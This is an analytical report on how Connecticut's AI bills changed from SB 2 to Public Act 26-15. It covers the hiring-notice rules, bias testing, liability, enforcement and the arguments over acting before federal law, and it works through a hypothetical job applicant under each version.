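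CBIA still worried that businesses would have to meet with any consumer who disagreed with a decision, but the limit on appeals ruled that out.

The amendment kept criminal penalties for sharing intimate deepfakes but modified them to vary with the number of recipients, the method of distribution and intent to harm the victim. It also required employers that gave notice of a mass layoff to disclose whether AI or another technological change had contributed. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis lists this disclosure requirement among the additions, along with an AI literacy program for schools and a plan for an AI safety institute. LCO 6685 would have set up a program for companies to test AI systems under relaxed rules, but LCO 8540 called only for a plan to create one.

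### The objections from Winfield and Hwang

Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat and member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted for the amended bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it". He was not on General Law, though he had co-chaired Judiciary when the Senate debated SB 2 in 2024. He said the provision on algorithmic discrimination was important to him and other caucus members. He also said that broken lives were often "the cost of business" and that he hoped the state would not break too many.

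The text supports his criticism well. A job applicant could have learned from the surviving notices that software had helped to reject her, but she couldn't have learned from one rejection that it rejected women more often than men. Detecting that requires comparing many decisions, and the amendment removed every requirement for companies to do so. Existing discrimination law still applied, but it made such bias no easier to detect than before SB 2.

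Hwang objected from the opposite direction, telling the Senate that even the revised bill was premature, rushed and overreaching, and that the state should watch and nurture AI. "We don't need to be the first," he said. "We need to be the best." In the Connecticut Senate Republicans' release *Senator Tony Hwang Votes Against SB 2* (2025), he added that compliance would cost small firms too much and that consumer appeals and documentation requirements would create, in the release's words, "new pathways for lawsuits".

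The lawsuit argument overstated what remained in the bill. The amendment had dropped developers' documentation duties and barred private suits over the notices and appeals. At most, a company's explanation to a rejected applicant might have helped her bring a claim under another law. Hwang also complained that the bill did too little about racial and cultural bias and called it "a missed opportunity for meaningful reform". He did not explain how the state could do more about bias without imposing on companies the kind of duties his colleagues had just negotiated away.

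Maroney answered Hwang on the floor. "This has never been about being first," he said, though he wanted Connecticut to be a leader. He said the aims were to protect residents, promote responsible use of AI and teach people the skills they would need.

No direct reply to Winfield is on record. Maroney had made a similar argument himself hours before the debate, telling reporters that some algorithms disfavored people whose names sounded Black and that "real harms" were already happening. The next day, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) still cited age bias in hiring algorithms and racial bias in loan rates. It also listed health care among the decisions that would require disclosure, although the deal had removed it.

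## The points in dispute and what the 2026 law settled

CT Mirror reported that SB 2 died in the House in both 2024 and 2025 because Governor Lamont threatened to veto it and the speaker, Matt Ritter, would not call a vote. Ritter, a Democrat like Lamont, also had doubts. In February 2025 he said "Colorado's not enough," meaning that one other state with such a law was too few. That May, the Senate removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, partly to win Lamont over. The bill still failed, so Lamont probably objected to more than that duty.

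O'Keefe, Lamont's economic development commissioner and chief innovation officer, presented the administration's case at the 2025 hearing. He supported the bill's training and development programs but argued that existing law was enough, that Connecticut was acting too early, and that companies might leave the state rather than comply.

Lamont's position changed in 2026. Maroney's SB 5 incorporated parts of two bills the governor wanted, SB 86 and HB 5037, including limits on children's use of social media. CT Mirror reported that Lamont and Maroney had a deal and that the House was then willing to vote.

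### Whether existing discrimination law was enough

According to MLex, O'Keefe testified that Connecticut's antidiscrimination statutes were already sufficient and that SB 2's new provisions were unnecessary. A year later, in February 2026, Attorney General William Tong issued a memorandum on AI and existing law that supported part of this argument. It emphasized that discrimination law applies whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, as Thomas noted in *Connecticut's AI Advisory*. CBIA summarized the memorandum for employers in *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026) and used the same reasoning against SB 5, telling the committee that state law already protected employees.

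This is hard to fault as a statement of the law, but it doesn't make bias easier to detect. The Commission on Women, Children, Seniors, Equity and Opportunity told the committee in 2026 that employers increasingly use AI in occupations with many women, especially Black and Latina women. It also cited a UNESCO report that found signs of gender bias in large language models. That is good evidence that such models can be biased, but it doesn't measure bias in the hiring products that Connecticut employers buy. Someone would have to test those products, as the original version of SB 2 would have required.

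SB 5 added O'Keefe's view of existing law to the employment discrimination statute. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of an automated tool. The rule took effect on October 1, 2026, and covers hiring, firing, pay and other conditions of employment. It does not mention lending, housing or insurance, which SB 2 covered.

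The committee's version of SB 5, LCO 3227, would have given employers more reason to test their software for bias. The committee staff's March report described anti-bias testing as "a defense against discrimination claims", but the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes a weaker provision. The state's civil rights commission or a court would have had to consider any evidence of testing, or the lack of it, when deciding whether an employer had discriminated. An employer could have used test results to help its case, while a failure to test might have counted against it.

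The final act says only that the commission or court "may consider" evidence of testing, including its quality, its results and the employer's response. It doesn't mention a lack of testing. This partly addresses a complaint from the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association, a trade group, that the draft mandated testing without clear standards. It also removes much of the pressure on employers to look for bias.

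Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* notes that the act, unlike New York City's law, does not require employers to have a stand-alone bias audit. The act is stricter for state agencies, which must complete an impact assessment when they acquire an AI system.

### Who is liable and who can enforce the law

Unions asked the committee to let workers sue. Ed Hawthorne of the Connecticut AFL-CIO also wanted impact assessments before employers used any automated hiring tool. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, argued that violations would be hard to correct without private suits. The concern is reasonable because the attorney general's office is unlikely to pursue every missing notice.

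Business groups wanted a narrower bill. The telecommunications association asked lawmakers to cover only decisions that no person oversees, the American Staffing Association said notices after a decision were not feasible, and CBIA wanted exemptions for small businesses. There is also a reasonable case against private suits, because a missing notice may do an applicant little harm, while a class action over thousands of them could cost an employer a great deal.

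LCO 3227 would have given workers a limited way to seek enforcement without going through the attorney general. It made an employer's failure to give advance notice of an automated tool a discriminatory practice, so an applicant could have complained to the civil rights commission about the missing notice itself. On April 21 the Senate replaced the text with Senate Amendment A, LCO 4418, which removed that option. The House accepted the changes without further amendment. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5 (File 338, as amended by Senate "A")* (2026) lists them.

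| Provision | LCO 3227, March 2026 | LCO 4418 and Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those with more than a trivial effect on an employment decision | Those that meaningfully alter the decision |
| Targeted job advertising | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Written notice before a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Yes | None |
| Personal data from third parties | Right to examine and correct | None |
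| Failure to give notice | Unfair trade practice and discriminatory practice | Unfair trade practice only |
| Discrimination through an automated tool | Specific ban | Use of the tool is no defense |
| Evidence of anti-bias testing | Commission or court must consider it, or its absence | Commission or court may consider it |
| Private suits over the disclosure rules | None | None |
| 60 days to fix a violation | If the attorney general offers it | Same, for violations through December 31, 2027 |

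The right to correct third-party data was probably the most useful thing applicants lost. Committee staff had compared it to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that lets consumers see and dispute the information behind a credit decision. An applicant can check her own résumé for mistakes but may never see a profile the employer bought from a data company.

Amendment A made one change that unions wanted by removing LCO 3227's "safe harbor" program. The program would have shielded participating companies from some claims under the state's privacy and consumer protection laws. SEIU 32BJ, a service workers' union, had asked the committee to close safe harbor loopholes.

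Under the act, a developer must give employers the information they need for their notices, but only if the tool was marketed, sold or set up for employment decisions. A developer can also take over an employer's disclosure duties by contract. The act imposes no duty of reasonable care on developers or employers. An employer that discriminates is liable under the older employment law, and an applicant might try to hold the developer liable under that law's ban on aiding discrimination. But the new no-defense rule applies only to complaints against employers.

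Lawmakers left part of the liability question for later. The act creates a working group whose duties include recommending who should be liable when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, acts for a small business.

### Whether Connecticut should act before Congress

In 2024 opponents could argue that AI regulation belonged to Congress and federal agencies. By February 2025, after President Trump's election, few people on either side expected federal rules. Martin Looney, the state Senate's Democratic leader, said the election had made federal action impossible for four years. According to CT Mirror, O'Keefe did not dispute this. He objected that a state with 1% of the US population should not be the second, after Colorado, to define how AI regulation would work.

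Lemar replied that some academic research supported creating regulatory structures at the start of an industrial revolution, before an industry becomes entrenched. O'Keefe did not respond. Lemar's point is a reason for early regulation in general, but it doesn't show that a small state should go first.

Colorado's experience partly supports O'Keefe's caution. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's law in 2024 "with reservations" and was seeking changes by the following February. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado amended its law on May 15, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*. That was two weeks after Connecticut's House passed SB 5, so the amendment can't explain the vote.

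But Colorado still chose to regulate. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* describes Colorado's new law as broader than Connecticut's. Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* adds that Connecticut's act covers a wider range of employment actions, including discipline and training. A drawback of acting early is that a Connecticut company that had prepared for Colorado's original rules would have had to revise its plans.

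Federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI had failed by then. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration kept discouraging state regulation, but Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

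Lamont was among those who acted without waiting for the federal government. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we can no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing". He was talking mainly about children and social media, so the remark doesn't show that he had come to accept the case for SB 2.

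Stephen Harding, the Senate Republican leader, still thought the state should wait. CT Mirror reported that he told the Senate he feared writing state law on a technology that was "evolving by literally the second", and that regulation "should be done at the federal level". His concern about the pace of change also applies to federal law, which is usually harder to amend. His point about Connecticut's size was stronger, because companies that operate nationally must now follow one more state's rules.

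### Whether the duties would drive away investment

O'Keefe warned in 2025 of a "chilling effect" on the state's economy. He cited past bans on new technologies that had harmed economies, but SB 2 would have regulated AI rather than banned it. Trinity Health of New England, which owns six hospitals, complained more specifically that SB 2 reached practically every use of AI in health care, where hospitals already used it for tasks from reading images to scheduling patients. The complaint was evidence that the bill would be hard to apply, but not that investors would leave.

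Neither O'Keefe nor CBIA offered a measurement of the investment Connecticut stood to lose. Polis's reservations in Colorado don't provide one either, since they are evidence of political concern, not lost business. Some Connecticut companies backed the 2026 bill, SB 5. Rock Vitale of Easie, which helps businesses adopt AI, called its concentration on employment decisions a "smart, focused approach". His support isn't evidence of how companies would have reacted to SB 2, which covered far more.

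Lawmakers ended the dispute by reducing what the bill required of businesses. The act's rules on automated decisions apply only to employment, and they exclude scheduling, productivity monitoring and minor changes to a person's tasks. Jones reported in the Hartford Business Journal that legal experts considered the narrower scope good news for businesses. CBIA's *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* still advises employers to make an inventory of their résumé screeners, interview analyzers and candidate-ranking tools.

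The act also requires a plan for a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies could test products under reduced legal requirements. Recommendations for legislation are due by January 1, 2028. Lamont's office said that the law establishes the program, but the text requires only the plan.

Some technology companies face stricter rules than employers do. From January 1, 2027, operators of companion chatbots must try to detect signs of suicide or self-harm, tell users that the chatbot is not a person when they might mistake it for one, and prevent sexual or manipulative exchanges with minors. Frontier developers, which train the largest AI models, may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a company of that size, but the attorney general can also seek a court order.

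### One applicant under three texts

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. A résumé-ranking tool places her 40th out of 60 applicants, and the employer interviews only the top ten. The tool marked her down because a data company wrongly reported a gap in her work history and because she has worked part-time. Lowering scores for part-time work puts more women than men at a disadvantage.

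Under SB 2 as the committee reported it in 2025, the employer would have had to assess the tool for discrimination and review it every year, so it might have discovered the part-time problem before she applied. It would have told her about the tool in advance and given her the main reasons for her rejection. She could then have examined her data, corrected the false gap and appealed. She could not have appealed over the part-time pattern, because that information was accurate.

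Under **SB 2 as the Senate passed it**, she would still have received a notice and the main reasons for her rejection. She could have corrected the false gap and appealed, but the bill would not have let her see the data first. Nobody would have had to check whether the tool put women at a disadvantage.

**The 2026 law.** If the employer starts using the tool on or after October 1, 2027, it must send her a written notice before it makes a decision. The notice must include:

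- the tool's trade name and purpose, and the kind of decision involved;
- the categories of personal data it will use, how it will assess them and where they came from;
- contact details for the employer.

The employer may withhold trade secrets, but it must say that it is doing so and why. The legislature's analysis of the amended bill describes this notice as one for decisions that are "not adverse", but the act does not limit it to those decisions.

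She might learn from the notice that a data company was involved, but after the rejection the act gives her no right to an explanation, a correction of the false gap or an appeal. A separate 2025 privacy law, SB 1295, may help her. CT Mirror reported that it lets people opt out of automated decisions in several areas, including employment, and question the results. But the state's privacy act exempts some businesses and industries, so she could not count on it.

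If she suspects sex discrimination, she can complain to the civil rights commission, and the employer cannot use the software as a defense. She would still need evidence about how the tool treats women in general. The tool's trade name could help, because a lawyer or journalist could use it to look for other applicants ranked by the same product. If the problem was an inaccurate record, she is worse off under the 2026 law than under either version of SB 2. If it was a biased pattern, the Senate's version would have told her more about her own rejection, while the 2026 law makes her legal position clearer if she complains.

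### Why the committee's leaders backed SB 5

Cicarella spoke against SB 2 in the Judiciary Committee in 2025, and CT Mirror reported that he shared O'Keefe's concerns. A year later he spent much of the first hour of the Senate debate asking Maroney to explain SB 5 to their colleagues. He then supported it, saying, "I think that this will do more good than any negative." He had already accepted disclosure rules in the 2025 compromise, and SB 5 required less of most companies.

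Rutigliano took a similar part in the House, where he discussed the bill at length with Gary Turco, the committee's vice chair. He said the bill "isn't overbearing" and would not stifle innovation or economic development. He thought the state needed to start setting "parameters" for AI. Several other House Republicans said the bill had dealt with many of their worries about small businesses.

Lemar described the bill as "protecting people without stopping that innovation". Maroney told the Senate that "sometimes these machines get things wrong", and after the signing he said the law "shields residents from potential bias in the hiring process". That last claim overstates the employment provisions. Applicants will learn that an employer is using a tool, and the employer can't blame the tool for discrimination, but no private employer has to check for bias.

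Senator Rob Sampson, a Republican from Wolcott, objected to the process. "I just got this bill," he told the Senate, complaining of three or four complete rewrites in about 24 hours. Maroney had introduced the final text, about 40 sections long, that afternoon. Maroney had told CT Mirror that morning that lawmakers were combining bills because the session was running out of time. Sampson's complaint was fair for the Senate, but the House had more than a week with the text before it voted.

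### After October 1, 2026

Much of the act took effect on October 1, but the employment notices are not required for another year. The Connecticut Attorney General's September announcement, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), could confuse employers because it lists written notices among the new requirements without giving their later date.

The duty to send employment notices begins on October 1, 2027, so the attorney general has no missing notices to pursue yet. Employers will have only a short chance to fix violations, because the cure provision covers only violations through the end of that year. The duty applies to an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after the start date, which the act defines as putting the tool into use. An employer whose software was already running before then might argue that it owes no notice.

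Congress could still override the act. In Connecticut, the next proposals may come from the act's working group, which must report by February 1, 2027, less than a month after the new session opens. Its tasks include proposing rules for general-purpose AI models and reviewing other states' laws. Tong has said that states will have to "keep updating and strengthening our laws".
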